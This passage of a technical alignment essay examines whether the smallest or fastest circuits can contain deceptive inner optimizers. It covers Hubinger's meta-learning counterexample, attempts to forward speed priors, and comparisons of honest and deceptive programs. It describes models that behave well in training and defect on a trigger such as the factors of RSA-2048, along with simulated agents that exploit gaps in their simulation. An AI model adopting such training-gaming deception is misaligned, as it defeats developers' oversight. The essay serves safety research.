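In Kosoy's counterexample, we play a series of games against another agent and train a circuit to predict its moves. The circuit has to model this opponent, so it already contains an adversary. Kosoy adds some assumptions to address the objection that the task itself asked for an adversary.

The opponent knows that the later games will differ from the training games. During training, it copies the moves of a decoy agent, which looks for a strategy whose best reply is itself easy to beat. We learn that reply, and the opponent beats it in the later games. Kosoy concludes that the minimal circuit contains the decoy.

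Rock-paper-scissors is a minimal example. The opponent plays rock in every training game, we learn to play paper, and it then switches to scissors. The circuit in this case contains no agent, because always predicting "rock" takes almost no gates. The circuit has to contain the decoy's search only if each game needs a different trap and there are too many traps to store.

Either way, the agent that beats us is the real opponent. A perfect model of the training games, of any size, would still have left us exposed. Kosoy notes that this is still a problem for alignment, and it clearly is for anyone who trains on data from an adversary. But we learn little from it about whether minimal circuits are daemons when the data come from a harmless source.

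### A person with time to spare

A third proposal comes closer to a counterexample. The task is to predict what Paul will say after thinking for n steps, where n is part of the input and can be any whole number up to k. One solution chains k copies of a circuit that advances a simulated Paul by one step, and adds a selector that picks his answer after step n. A smaller solution drops the selector and always reports the answer after step k.

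The smaller circuit works if Paul cooperates. On any input that might come up in training, he settles on an answer by step n and doesn't change it. If he knows an input can't be from training, he can use the remaining steps to plan and give whatever answer serves his purposes.

Someone replied that a circuit with a single step would be even smaller and just as accurate. That would be true if Paul's answer never changed after the first step. But if he gives better answers after thinking for longer, the circuit needs the later steps to be as accurate.

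A better reply is to remove the part of Paul that recognizes training inputs. Suppose there are 1,000 steps and his answer is 100 bits long. Choosing between two bits takes about three gates, so a selector for the whole answer takes about 300 gates per step, or 300,000 in total. If Paul needs more than 300 gates per step to recognize training inputs, replacing that ability with the selector makes the circuit smaller.

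The example already allows for this. If Paul's mind works like a neural network, the part that recognizes training inputs may also contribute to his ordinary answers, so nobody could remove it cleanly. On training inputs, its contributions would look like noise.

The task requires simulating Paul, so an assumption that excludes embedded agents would exclude this example too. But the task doesn't require running him past step n. The circuit runs him longer only because this saves gates, and the extra steps give him the time he needs to plan. Selecting for small circuits is therefore partly responsible for the danger here, which it wasn't in the previous two examples.

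Another comment describes a task for which general-purpose parts might make a circuit smaller. The task breaks up into many instances of two problems, A and B. Suppose that an input never contains more than 100 instances of A, 100 of B or 120 in total, and that a circuit for one instance takes 1,000 gates. Building 100 circuits for each problem takes 200,000 gates. If a general circuit can solve either problem with 1,500 gates, 120 copies take 180,000, so the general design is smaller if directing each instance to a free copy takes fewer than 20,000 gates. This design contains no agent, but its parts can do more than any single input requires, and an agent could use that kind of spare ability.

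### People in a cheap room

A circuit that predicts several people in a room should use most of its gates to model the people and as few as possible for the chairs and desks. A commenter worried that this could lead to unwanted optimization, because the simulated people might notice how crude their surroundings are, conclude that they are in a simulation and start to act on that belief.

If this happened often in training, the predictions would be wrong and the circuit would fail. The furniture therefore only has to be good enough to keep the people behaving normally on the inputs that D usually produces. On an unusual input, perhaps one in which somebody examines a desk closely, the people could discover the truth and try to influence whoever reads the predictions.

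Unlike a downstream daemon, these people don't reason about whether to cooperate during training, so the removal argument fails because there is no such reasoning to delete. The failure resembles the bouncing spheres example, where the smallest circuit leaves out collisions that never occur in training. It is worse here because a person who encounters the gap in the model can respond to it. Still, the people are in the circuit because the task is to predict people.

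### Ties between good answers

One commenter considered a program that finds a short route for a travelling salesman by trying every possibility. A daemon that wanted the salesman to visit a particular city first could make the program try routes that start there before the others. If several routes are equally good, the program returns the first one it finds, so the daemon sometimes gets the route it wants, and the user loses nothing as measured by R.

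The removal argument shows that an agent's reasoning uses gates, but one fixed search order needn't use more gates than another. A minimal circuit can therefore have a bias that happens to serve someone's interests. The circuit wouldn't contain an agent that chose the bias, so it wouldn't be a daemon in Christiano's sense. The bias could still do harm if R doesn't distinguish between outcomes whose differences matter to us.

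### What remains of the claim

Dai's upstream daemons are a counterexample to the broad claim that a minimal circuit never pursues the wrong goal, and the simulator of Turing machines is a counterexample to the literal claim that a minimal circuit never contains an agent. Kosoy's game and the two examples with simulated people all use tasks that involve modelling somebody, so they don't settle whether a minimal circuit can be a downstream daemon when the task doesn't require an agent.

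*Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* conjectures that a minimal program that reaches a given level of performance isn't deceptive, and limits this conjecture to tasks "that do not require deception to solve". "Minimal" can refer to the number of gates, the depth of a circuit, or the average or maximum number of steps.

The restriction excludes a lot. People sometimes deceive one another, so a circuit that predicts them accurately may have to model deception. Even Christiano's first example, a circuit that predicts his own behaviour, models an agent with goals.

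The removal argument also supports the conjecture better when circuit size means gate count than when it means depth. Deleting an agent's reasoning always reduces the number of gates, but it may not reduce the depth, because the reasoning could run in parallel with a longer computation that the task needs. A circuit containing a schemer could then tie for the smallest depth with a circuit that has none.

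When size is measured in gates, the main challenge to the safety of the smallest circuit is Hubinger's construction, in which that circuit does its own learning. In 2021, Christiano called the construction a reasonably convincing negative answer to his question of whether the smallest circuits are free of hostile agents.

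## Learning inside a minimal circuit

The removal argument applies to reasoning in a circuit's fixed wiring. Evan Hubinger's counterexample is a circuit that acquires its reasoning while it runs. For each problem it receives, the circuit searches for a policy that does well and then follows that policy. The policy is only a pattern of zeros and ones on the wires, so if it turns out to be deceptive, there are no gates to delete. Hubinger worked on the idea at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano, and published it in September 2019 in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*

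Suppose every input contains twenty labelled pictures and one new picture, which the circuit has to label in the same way. In one input the labels might separate birds from other animals, and in the next, edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Hubinger finds it plausible that the fastest way to solve all such tasks is some form of machine learning, since that is how people solve them. Researchers call this meta-learning because the system has to learn how to learn.

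Such a circuit might consist of a trainer and a runner. The trainer turns the twenty examples into 8,000 bits, which set the 1,000 weights of a small neural network. The runner then applies the network to the new picture. The runner needs the same gates whatever the weights are, so a harmless network takes as many gates as a harmful one. Deleting some of the runner's gates might disable the harmful network, but it would disable the useful ones too. A network with 1,000 weights is far too small to scheme, but a circuit with room for a larger one would have the same problem. Hubinger makes the same point when he says that the fastest search algorithm doesn't produce the fastest model.

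### Two assumptions

Hubinger's proof describes each task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of making decisions in an environment that responds to them. It has five parts:

- X, the set of possible states;
- A, the set of possible actions;
- p(x), the probability of starting in state x;
- P(y | x, a), the probability that action a in state x leads to state y;
- r(x, a), the reward for taking action a in state x.

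"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state, and V_T(π) is the expected total reward from following π in task T. In the picture tasks, a state consists of the twenty examples and the new picture, an action is a label, and the task ends after one step with a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one.

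A circuit is a policy in this sense because it takes the bits of a state as input and outputs the bits of an action. It has no memory, so a task with several steps would have to include the examples in every state, and the circuit would have to learn from them again at each step.

The proof uses a yes-or-no test for deception, C(π, x), which is true if π behaves deceptively in state x. π counts as deceptive if the test is true in at least one state, even if that state never occurs in training. In the discussion under the essay, Hubinger imagines a model that does whatever training rewards until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, and then acts catastrophically. Nobody had factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, so nobody could have tested the model on its factors beforehand.

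The proof then makes two assumptions:

- **Search:** for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit with an average score of at least B works by searching for a good policy and then running it. We can call this circuit L.
- **Deception:** the set contains a task, T_bad, on which L finds a deceptive policy and runs it.

The deception assumption is interesting only if the search returns a deceptive policy even though an honest one would score just as well on T_bad, because the assumption would be trivial if only a deceptive policy could do well.

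Hubinger's reason to expect this is that many short programs are powerful optimizers with simple objectives, and the simplest program that does well on a hard enough task is probably one of them. Most simple objectives aren't the ones we want, but many optimizers with such objectives would still perform well in training because being selected helps them pursue those objectives. A search that favours simple policies may therefore return a deceptive one. Hubinger adds that if real-world data mostly follow a simplicity prior, any fast learning method has to favour simple policies to some extent.

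The danger that Christiano saw in the universal prior would then reappear inside a circuit chosen for its small size. The danger would be reduced, because a circuit with a billion gates can't simulate a universe for long enough for a civilization to evolve. The inner search could find only agents that run on far less computation.

### Merging the tasks

Christiano had asked about the smallest circuit for a single problem, whereas L is the smallest circuit for a set of them. Hubinger closes this gap by combining N tasks into one large task:

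1. Its states are all the states of the original tasks. Each state carries a label for the task it came from, so two tasks never share a state.
2. The actions available in a state are those of its original task.
3. To start, pick one of the N tasks at random and then a starting state from that task. A state x of task T therefore has a starting probability of p_T(x)/N.
4. Within a task, actions lead to the same states as before with the same probabilities. The probability of moving from one task to another is zero.
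5. Rewards are the same as before, and so is the required score, B.

We can now work out the value V*(π) of a policy in the merged task. It is the sum, over all starting states, of each state's probability times the reward that π can expect from there. Every starting state belongs to one task, so we can add up the states of each task separately. Since the process never leaves the task in which it starts, the reward expected from a state is the same as in the original task. The states of task T therefore contribute V_T(π)/N, and the total is

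V*(π) = (1/N) × the sum of V_T(π) over all N tasks.

This is the average score on the set. If a policy scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 on three tasks, it scores 0.7 on the merged task.

A circuit therefore reaches B on the merged task exactly when its average on the set is at least B. The same circuits qualify in both cases, so the smallest ones are also the same, and L is a minimal circuit for the merged task. The merged task contains all the states of T_bad, including the one in which L behaves deceptively. L is therefore a deceptive minimal circuit for a single task.

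The smallest circuit for T_bad alone may still be honest. L could contain that circuit as a special case, with a few more gates to recognize T_bad and switch to the honest policy. But if the deceptive policy scores just as well, those extra gates don't improve the score, so the smallest circuit will not have them. In this example the removal argument works against safety, because the computation it removes is a safeguard.

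Hubinger says L is in a sense trying to do the right thing, since it looks for a policy that solves the problem it was given. Hubinger and colleagues had concentrated on systems that learn the wrong objective, whereas L may have exactly the right objective and be dangerous because of how it searches. In Christiano's terms, L need not be a daemon itself, but during a run it can produce one that then chooses the output.

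### How little the proof uses

A commenter on the essay pointed out that the proof doesn't use any property of C. It would still hold if C stood for some other behaviour, such as calling a bird a mushroom. If the smallest circuit for a set of tasks does this on one of them, the smallest circuit for the merged task does it too. The proof doesn't use the search assumption either, so it works for any L that is minimal for the set and deceptive on some task in it, however L arrives at its answers.

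The commenter also pointed out that the converse is trivial. If a single task has a deceptive minimal circuit, so does the set containing only that task. So the open problem of whether a minimal circuit for a set of tasks can be deceptive on one of them is equivalent to the open problem of whether a minimal circuit for a single task can be deceptive.

"Any behaviour" is slightly too broad, because merging must not change the outcome of the test. A circuit that is wrong for most starting states of T_bad might be right for most starting states of the merged task, so a test for being wrong most of the time doesn't carry over. A test for being wrong in at least one state does carry over, and Hubinger's test for deception is of this kind.

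Hubinger agreed that the result is more general and thought the generalization worth exploring. But he said he would be much less confident that the assumptions hold for other behaviours, and that he had described the search in detail to explain why they might hold for deception. That's a reasonable defence of the essay, though it means the formal part provides no evidence that minimal circuits deceive. The evidence has to come from the account of learning, especially whether one set of tasks could satisfy both assumptions.

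Hubinger thinks that such a set could arise naturally, because any sufficiently diverse environment includes some tasks that require learning. He cites an argument by Ortega and colleagues that a learner with limited capacity can begin to meta-learn even when all its data come from one source. A commenter objected that their proof concerns when training on one source is equivalent to training on several, and doesn't address whether the trained model searches for anything. Hubinger accepted this description of the proof, but took the broader lesson to be that a model can learn a learning algorithm without being given a meta-learning task. He counts a learning algorithm as a kind of search.

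### Would the smallest circuit learn at all?

Rohin Shah doubted the search assumption. People train image classifiers because they can't write down a program that recognizes images directly. If they could, running it would be faster than training a classifier. A minimal circuit needn't be one that anybody could find, so Shah questioned why it would contain a search for something that could be wired in from the start.

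He pointed out that this is the removal argument again, except that we replace a search with its result. For a set of tasks, the circuit could use nested if-statements to identify which task it faces and then follow the best policy for that task.

In a predictable environment, the stored policies can be very small. If a task takes 100 steps and involves no randomness, the circuit only needs to store the best action for each step. But if each step can turn out in two ways, there are 2^100 possible histories, and no circuit could store an action for each. Shah expected the solution in that case to combine stored answers at a higher level of abstraction, which might be enough to avoid deception.

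Hubinger replied that a table may be fast but makes a large circuit. He also thought that some sets of tasks are too large for a table even if only speed matters. His example is finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function, roughly one with a single valley. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly stepping downhill, and he would be surprised if anything very different were faster for all such functions.

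Shah agreed that no table can cover an infinite set of inputs, but noted that real sets of inputs are always finite. Even for an infinite set, he expected good heuristics to beat a general optimization method as long as the inputs have some structure. For example, the lowest point of the parabola ax² + bx + c, with a positive, is at x = −b/(2a), so a circuit can compute it without descent. Convex functions in general have no such formula, so Hubinger's example is a good one for the search assumption.

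However, gradient descent on a convex function doesn't support the deception assumption, because it returns only the position of the lowest point, which can't be deceptive. Hubinger's argument requires tasks that are too varied to solve with stored answers and whose solutions are complex enough to include agents. Shah revisited the argument for a newsletter and called it an intriguing hypothesis, but he wasn't yet convinced.

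### When learning takes fewer gates than storage

In a footnote, Hubinger concedes that the smallest circuit for a few tasks will probably resemble a lookup table. But every additional task makes the table larger, while a learner can handle the new task with the gates it already has. With enough tasks, the learner must be smaller than the table.

Suppose each stored policy takes 10^4 gates and a learner takes 10^9. Storing policies for N tasks then takes N × 10^4 gates, which equals 10^9 when N is 10^5. The smallest circuit therefore stores policies if there are fewer than 100,000 tasks and learns them if there are more.

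These figures are invented, but they roughly fit the small network described earlier. Its 1,000 weights of eight bits each make 8,000 bits, and a table needs about one gate per stored bit. To train the network, suppose the learner goes through the twenty examples 50 times, with about six arithmetic operations per weight for each example. That makes six million operations. At about 200 gates per operation, the learner needs 1.2 billion gates, because a circuit can't reuse its gates for the next step of training. (Both designs also need a runner for the finished network, which takes less than a million gates.)

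A set of more than 100,000 tasks is easy to construct, since there are 2^20, or about a million, ways to sort twenty pictures into two groups. But most of these ways are arbitrary, so the twenty labels would not help predict the label of the next picture. A learner does well on the tasks that have a pattern, and a circuit may be able to store the patterns using fewer gates than it would need to store a separate policy for every task.

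### What the calculation leaves out

Different policies can share parts. A policy for birds and a policy for mushrooms both have to detect edges and colours, and the circuit needs only one set of gates for this. Suppose that a shared core takes ten million gates and each task then needs only 1,000 gates of its own:

| Number of tasks | Separate policies (millions of gates) | Shared core (millions of gates) | Learner (millions of gates) |
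|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 11 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 110 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,010 | 1,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,010 | 1,000 |

The break-even point rises from 100,000 tasks to 990,000. In general, it equals (learner − core)/(gates per additional task), so the more the tasks share their parts, the more tasks a circuit can handle before learning would make it smaller.

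A circuit can share more computation across tasks if its parts can be combined. Suppose it has detectors for 1,000 features, such as "red" or "has wings", and each detector takes 10^4 gates. Any two features define a task, such as picking out things that are red and have wings, so there are about half a million tasks. Applying every detector to all 21 pictures takes 210 million gates, and checking every pair of features against the twenty labels takes roughly 60 million more. The total is about a quarter of the gates the learner needs.

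This design matches Shah's description because it relies on stored heuristics, but it also searches by trying half a million pairs and using one that fits. I expect such a search to be harmless, because it only chooses among combinations of fixed parts and the removal argument still applies to every part. The set of candidates a minimal circuit searches through may therefore matter more than whether it searches at all. Hubinger's argument applies only if those candidates include whole policies that can plan.

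The calculation also assumes the learner does equally well on every task. The required score B applies to the average, so a circuit with stored policies can skip some tasks. If each stored policy scores 1, each skipped task scores 0 and B is 0.9, the circuit needs policies for only 90% of the tasks, and the break-even point rises to about 111,000. A learner that has seen only twenty examples might average 0.85, in which case it would fail to qualify however few gates it had.

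The learner also depends on its input: it can learn to recognize mushrooms because the input includes labelled mushrooms. If the input gave only the task's number, the learner would have nothing to learn from, and the circuit would have to store the policy or compute it from the number. A learner of fixed size also cannot handle an unlimited variety of tasks, but Hubinger's argument only requires the learner to grow more slowly than the table.

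### Searching for answers within one task

A similar trade-off arises within a single task, where a circuit could either store the answer to every input or search for it. One researcher at first assumed that a minimal circuit would never search and would instead store something like a compressed table of a search's results. Vanessa Kosoy replied that a circuit of about t² gates can simulate any program that runs for t steps, so a fairly quick search doesn't need a very large circuit.

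For 40-bit inputs, a full table has about 10^12 answers. The number of gates needed to run a search is at most about the square of the number of steps it takes. A search that takes 40³, or 64,000, steps therefore needs at most about four billion gates, which makes it far smaller than the table. Trying all 2^40 candidates takes about 10^12 steps and could require 10^24 gates, so the table is smaller. The researcher concluded that minimal circuits switch from searching to storing answers when search time grows about exponentially with input length.

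This weakens Shah's claim that the result of a search can always replace the search. A circuit has to give the right answer for every input that matters, and storing all those answers can take far more gates than the search does, even though each answer is short. Still, searching for the answer for one input, as a chess program does, is different from searching for a policy with goals of its own.

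### The same trade-off under a speed prior

How we penalize computation affects the comparison even more than the number of tasks does. If only running time counts, storing policies beats learning them for any finite set of tasks, as long as looking up a policy takes less time than training one. Shah's objection is strongest in this case.

The penalty on learning is weakest under a prior such as S_Kt, which penalizes a program by length + log₂ t. Suppose a learning program is 10,000 bits long and trains for 10^9 steps. Its penalty is about 10,030 bits. Two stored policies of 8,000 bits each have a penalty of 16,000 bits before we count their running time. The learner therefore has the lower penalty from the second task onward, compared with the 100,001st when we count gates. Hubinger presented his argument as one about minimal circuits, but its search assumption is much easier to satisfy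 under a speed prior that penalizes time only logarithmically.

Hubinger concluded that a penalty on computation can't be the whole solution to deception, though it might be part of one. He also warned that the example doesn't carry over directly to real machine-learning systems. Because the argument is about the worst case, one suitable set of tasks would be enough to refute a general guarantee that minimal circuits are safe, even if the minimal circuits for most tasks were.

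### Is minimization the cause?

In June 2021, Christiano returned to the discussion under *Open question* and called Hubinger's argument a "reasonably convincing negative answer". "Reasonably convincing" seems about right, because Hubinger doesn't identify a specific set of tasks that satisfies both assumptions.

Christiano then asked, more narrowly, whether the search for minimal circuits can itself be responsible for deception, or whether something else always is. In Hubinger's example, minimization selects only the circuit that runs the inner search. The inner search is the immediate cause of the deception, and it may select policies for their simplicity and need not favor those with few gates.

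But minimizing circuit size can also select the more dangerous of two learners. Suppose one learner uses 1 billion gates and sometimes returns a deceptive policy, while another uses 1.1 billion because it checks for deception. If both reach the required score, minimization selects the first and so removes the protection against deceptive policies that the learner's own search produces.

In the earlier example, the circuit simulates Paul for longer than necessary because doing so saves gates. This comes closer to making minimization the cause. But Paul, who uses the extra time to plan, is already part of the task, so the example doesn't show that minimization can produce a schemer from a task without one.

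The answer matters because, if a method of minimization were both safe and competitive with other methods, developers could try to get any learning inside the circuit to use it too. Christiano thought it was "totally unclear" whether that could work, but he found it plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample shouldn't deter people from penalizing computation.

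## Making inner searches pay for computation too

Hubinger's counterexample works because a search for a program usually finishes sooner if it doesn't have to find the fastest one. Similarly, people in a hurry to leave the house start walking without first working out which route takes the fewest steps.

A search has to generate each candidate program, run it on some examples and score the result. Then it runs the winner on the real question. For n candidates,

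total time = n × (generating + running + scoring) + final run.

Suppose a search tries 1,000 candidate programs, each of which takes 100 steps to generate, 1,000 to run and 100 to score. Running the winner once more brings the total to 1,201,000 steps, and that final run is less than a tenth of a percent of it. A winner that ran twice as fast would save 500 steps in the final run, but trying one more candidate takes 1,200, so the quickest search stops at the first program that is good enough.

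Hubinger writes in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that such a search favours "reachable" programs, the ones it can find quickly, and expects these to be simple. In a Levin search, such as the one in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025), each extra bit of program length counts as much as a doubling of the running time. The search would therefore reach a deceptive policy before an honest one that is 20 bits longer, even if the deceptive policy took 500,000 times as long to run. So developers who penalize every gate could still end up with a circuit whose own search penalizes time only logarithmically.

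Alignment researchers call closing this gap "forwarding" the speed prior. A prior forwards if the search that scores best under it also uses that prior to choose among programs.

### An evaluator who knows the argument

In 2021 Christiano suggested that the person who judges a model's answers could close the gap. He assumed that the stakes are low, meaning that no single bad answer does much damage, and that developers had found a "safe" search, which penalizes computation in a way that never produces deception and still competes with other methods.

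The developers use the safe search to find a model M, but M then runs an unsafe search of its own. Suppose they ask M whether a new dam will last fifty years. M trains an inner model, X, on the records of old dams, and X wrongly predicts that the new dam will last. Nothing looks wrong, because X did well on some old records that M held back as a test.

The evaluator can't wait fifty years to check the forecast. The best evidence for it is that it came from X, which did well on the records. But M could have run the safe search on the same records and found a different inner model, X*, which predicts that the dam will fail. An evaluator who understands why the safe search is safer will trust X* when the two disagree, and so will give M a better score for using X*. Over many questions like this, training pushes M towards searching safely.

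Christiano wasn't surprised that this needs an informed evaluator, since a model that does risky thinking has to take the same precautions as its developers. A bigger difficulty is that the evaluator has to know how M found its inner model, but a circuit like Hubinger's outputs only an answer. The incentive also disappears on questions with known answers, because X and X* get the same score and a penalty on computation favours whichever search uses less of it.

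### Giving the model a search tool

In 2022 another researcher proposed building the safe search into the model as a ready-made part. The prior would count this part as a single gate, however large and slow it was, so calling it would nearly always add fewer gates to the count than building another search. The programs that the safe search found could call it too, which would make the searches inside them safe as well.

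If the model can invent a much better search, it will ignore the tool. Developers could notice this, because stronger models would use the tool less than weaker ones. They could then stop scaling up, find out what search the model was using instead, and improve the tool. Rewarding the model for using the tool wouldn't help, because it could make pointless calls and still do its own search.

A model that used the tool as a component of an unsafe search, for example by asking it for ideas and then assembling a program from them, would be harder to notice. Developers might prevent this by giving the tool far more computing power than the model has, but tools within tools would then soon require too much computing power. At some depth the developers would have to supply a weaker tool or forbid further calls, and the original problem would return.

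A narrower tool would only test candidates. The model would submit a program, and the tool would run it on a training set and return the average score. The prior would count computation inside the tool at a discount, so that the final run makes up more of the total. With a discount of 1,000 to 1, the search in the earlier example counts as 102,100 steps instead of 1,201,000. The final run is still only 1% of that, because nearly all the other steps go to generating the candidates. The penalty then favours programs that are quick to generate, which probably means short ones. A model might also get the discount for other work by submitting it as a test.

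### Running many programs in turn

The narrower tool was one of several ideas that a researcher mentored by Hubinger tried in the summer of 2022. Another was to look for a mixture of speed and simplicity that reproduces itself, meaning that the search that scores best under the mixture would apply the same mixture to its candidates. The researcher reported that roughly none of these ideas worked.

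To make this precise, the researcher assumed that inner searches dovetail. In each round, a dovetailer adds one new program to its list, starting with the shortest, and then runs every listed program for one more step. Suppose program A gives a correct answer after five steps, B runs forever, and C gives a correct answer after two steps. The table shows how many steps each has run.

| Round | A | B | C |
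|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 (finished) |

The dovetailer picks C, although A is shorter. A search that ran each program to the end before starting the next would have found A and never reached C. But if B had come first, that search would never have found anything. To avoid this, it would need a list of the programs that never stop, which would make its own code longer. So even the simplest searches tend to favour fast programs to some extent.

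The preference for short programs is still strong, because the number of programs doubles with each bit. A 20-bit program joins the list after about a million rounds and a 30-bit program after about a billion, so the shorter one can run for nearly a billion steps and still finish first. In general, the dovetailer picks the program with the lowest value of

a × (running time) + b × 2^length,

where a and b depend on how many steps it runs and how many programs it adds per round. If it adds 1,000 programs per round, the 30-bit program joins after about a million rounds, and the shorter one has to finish within about a million steps to win.

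The remaining task is to find a ratio of a to b that reproduces itself. The dovetailers differ in length only by the bits needed to store this ratio, and similar ratios can need very different numbers of bits. A ratio of 1 to 1 takes almost none, whereas 999 to 1,000 takes about 20, even though the two searches behave almost identically. The running time depends on where the good programs are in the list, which nobody knows in advance. A tiny change in the outer prior can therefore make a very different search the best one. Many fixed-point theorems require small changes to have small effects, so they don't apply here.

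The model may also be unrealistic, because under a strong time penalty a good search would use knowledge of the task instead of trying programs in order of length.

### Circuits that can't reuse their parts

The same researcher then tried restricting circuits to trees, in which each gate's output goes to only one place, though the inputs can still go to any number of gates. Suppose a tree has a separate subtree for each of several tasks. If one subtree were larger than its task required, replacing it with a smaller one would shrink the whole tree. So in the smallest tree, every subtree is the smallest for its own task, and the prior forwards.

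This is a sketch, not a proof, and its weak point seems to be the assumption of separate subtrees. A tree could contain one general learner that handles every task. But learning would take an extremely large number of gates, because a tree has to recompute a result each time it uses it. In the earlier picture example, the gates that train the network produce 8,000 bits, many of which the network uses more than once. Each use would need its own copy of the gates that computed the bit.

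Ordinary computation also takes many more gates in a tree. Checking whether an odd number of 1,024 bits are 1 takes 4,092 gates if we combine the bits in pairs using the four-gate circuit from the beginning. That circuit uses each of its inputs twice, so a tree needs two copies of every intermediate result, which raises the total to about 1.4 million gates. The researcher feared that such a prior might prevent nearly all generalization, since each additional hypothesis tested makes the tree larger. The smallest tree might then be little better than a lookup table.

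*Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors*, another 2022 essay, considers penalizing gates whose output never changes during training. A minimal circuit already has no such gates, but the essay suggests that circuits selected by this penalty alone would try complex programs first when they search. Complex programs can at least encode complex human values, but the gain in safety may be quite small because such a search won't necessarily reach programs with the right values early.

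### Separating the choice to search from the search

If developers could see the inner search, they could penalize the final program directly. The researcher's last design therefore gives the model two outputs: a bit that indicates whether it will answer the question itself or propose a program to do so, and the answer or program. A proposed program receives the question and either answers it or proposes another program, and this repeats until a program answers. The penalty counts only that last program's running time.

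It is hard to decide how much of the question to show the model when it writes a program. If it sees the whole question, it can take as long as it needs to work out the answer and then propose a program that merely prints it, which is much like the loophole Christiano found in BoMAI's first prior. But the model can't choose a program that suits the question if it knows nothing about it. The design needs a hint that gives the model partial information, and the researcher didn't know how to produce one.

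The programs higher in the chain also have no limit on their size or running time. Even a weak penalty on these programs might lead them to consider fewer candidates and leave out the fast ones. However, this version requires less than full forwarding, because the higher levels don't have to prefer fast programs as long as they don't exclude them.

### Finding where the last program starts

In December 2022 another researcher mentored by Hubinger proposed a way to penalize the computation used by the program that produces the answer, even when the search for that program is hidden. Suppose a model runs for a million steps, and the program that produces the answer takes only the last 1,000. The proposed penalty would count only those 1,000 steps, whereas an ordinary time penalty counts all million.

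To find the boundary, the developers pause training and retrain copies of the model, each to give the best different answer it can in less time. They cut the time by two steps for the first copy, then four, then eight, and so on. A copy that stops partway through the last program should fall back on the best earlier answer. Once the cut reaches back past the start of that program, the earlier answer should change too. The method needs about eleven retrained copies for a 1,000-step program each time the developers compute the penalty.

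The researcher offered this only as a sign that a solution might exist, since it takes far too much computation to use. It also assumes that retraining doesn't alter the search and that the model finishes one program before it starts the next, which a dovetailer doesn't do. A deceptive program could also plan for any length of time, then write a short program that gives the right answer and hand over to it. The developers would mistake the short program for the whole program and penalize only the short one.

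A penalty that worked perfectly might also be infeasible. If an unproven conjecture in complexity theory is true, training that could find minimal circuits in a reasonable time would make private-key cryptography impossible. Training that only came close to the minimum would avoid this conflict, but it might leave enough room for a deceptive program.

### Mazes with fire escapes

The same researcher used mazes as a toy case for an earlier attempt, which failed. Each maze has fire escapes that lead to a straight tunnel to the outside. The tunnel is always longer than the proper route but much easier to describe, so a preference for short descriptions favours the fire escape over the shorter walk through the maze.

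Three kinds of model could avoid the fire escapes throughout training. The first identifies fire escapes by their purpose and avoids them everywhere. The second has learned to avoid red doors marked "exit", so it would walk through a yellow one. The third, a deceptive model, solves mazes only to get through training and takes the fire escape afterwards.

The researcher planned to change the training data instead of the penalty. The model would sometimes get a whole maze to solve and otherwise get one with part of the route already drawn. The partly solved mazes would be easy enough to finish without an inner search, and the researcher hoped the model would combine the fast routines it learned on these to solve whole mazes.

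But the model might use those routines only on partly solved mazes and still start a search when given a full one. Some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, may have no useful parts. The researcher considered unfamiliar tasks the biggest problem, because the model would have no fast routine for them and would have to search. The example also treats steps through the maze as steps of computation, although finding the shortest route may take far more computation than finding a fire escape.

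Nobody appears to have published another attempt to forward a speed prior since then.

### Searches within searches

Forwarding would be especially hard if every search contained another. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* considers whether each level might find a faster search than the one above it, so that working something out keeps getting easier relative to storing it. The essay argues that this probably wouldn't go on for long. The outer search could probably have found the better strategy with a little more effort, and it's unclear how an inner search would determine, while answering a single question, that it should hand over to another. Nothing similar seems to have arisen in nature either. If the nesting stops after a few levels, the trade-off between time and length settles at a fixed rate, though that rate might penalize slow programs much less than the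 developers intended.

Hubinger also questions whether the gap is specific to speed priors. The simplest search needn't look for the simplest program, or even measure simplicity in the same way as the prior that selected it. Dovetailing, for example, is a very simple search that gives some preference to speed. The 2025 essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* suggests that the simplest algorithms that could grow into an intelligent system also have problems with inner optimization.

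This is a good reply to anyone who would rely on description length instead of penalizing time. But a length prior may select a search that penalizes time somewhat more than the prior does, while a speed prior may select one that penalizes it less. If slow programs are the dangerous ones, only the second mismatch removes a protection that the developers thought they had.

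## Whether deception costs time

Penalizing computation helps against deception only if deceptive programs take more time than honest ones that do equally well in training. A simple reason to expect this is that both kinds of program have to work out how to do the task, but a deceptive one also has to work out that doing the task serves its own goal.

However, a prior that penalizes only time tends to select lookup tables, so a usable prior must also penalize description length. A deceptive program may be shorter, because a program that behaves as intended only to serve its own goal can have a very simple goal. We therefore have to ask which program is favoured when both time and length are penalized.

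### Three programs that pass training

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares three programs that perform equally well in training. They share a planner, which searches for actions that serve a given goal, and a body of knowledge, which includes the existence of a training process and a world outside it.

- The honest program stores a goal that fits what training rewards, and pursues it.
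- The simple deceptive program stores the simplest possible goal. On each run it notices that it could pursue this goal better outside training, infers that it has to pass training first, works out what training rewards, and does that.
- The fast deceptive program stores both goals and a test of whether training is over. The test could look for the factors of RSA-2048, an example that Christiano used in 2019. The program pursues the rewarded goal until it finds them, and its own goal afterwards.

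| Program | Length beyond the shared parts | Time beyond the task itself |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | rewarded goal | looking up the goal |
| Simple deceptive | simplest goal; code for planning across training and the outside world | deciding to play along; working out the rewarded goal |
| Fast deceptive | rewarded goal; simplest goal; test | running the test; looking up the goal |

The fast deceptive program contains all of the honest program, plus a second goal and a test. It is longer and slower, so any prior that penalizes length and running time, in whatever proportion, gives it less weight than the honest program.

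The deceptive program's disadvantage is mostly its length. If the task takes a billion steps and the test takes a million, a weight of 1/t penalizes the test by only 0.0014 bits. But RSA-2048 is 2,048 bits long, and a program that doesn't already contain the number has to store it to recognize its factors. The universal prior, which has no penalty on time, would therefore also give more weight to the honest program.

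The comparison is only about which finished program a prior favours. A program could also pick up the wrong goal early in training, before it understands its situation, and later deceive its developers to protect that goal. The essay calls this path dependence and doesn't claim that a speed prior prevents it.

### The price of working it out again

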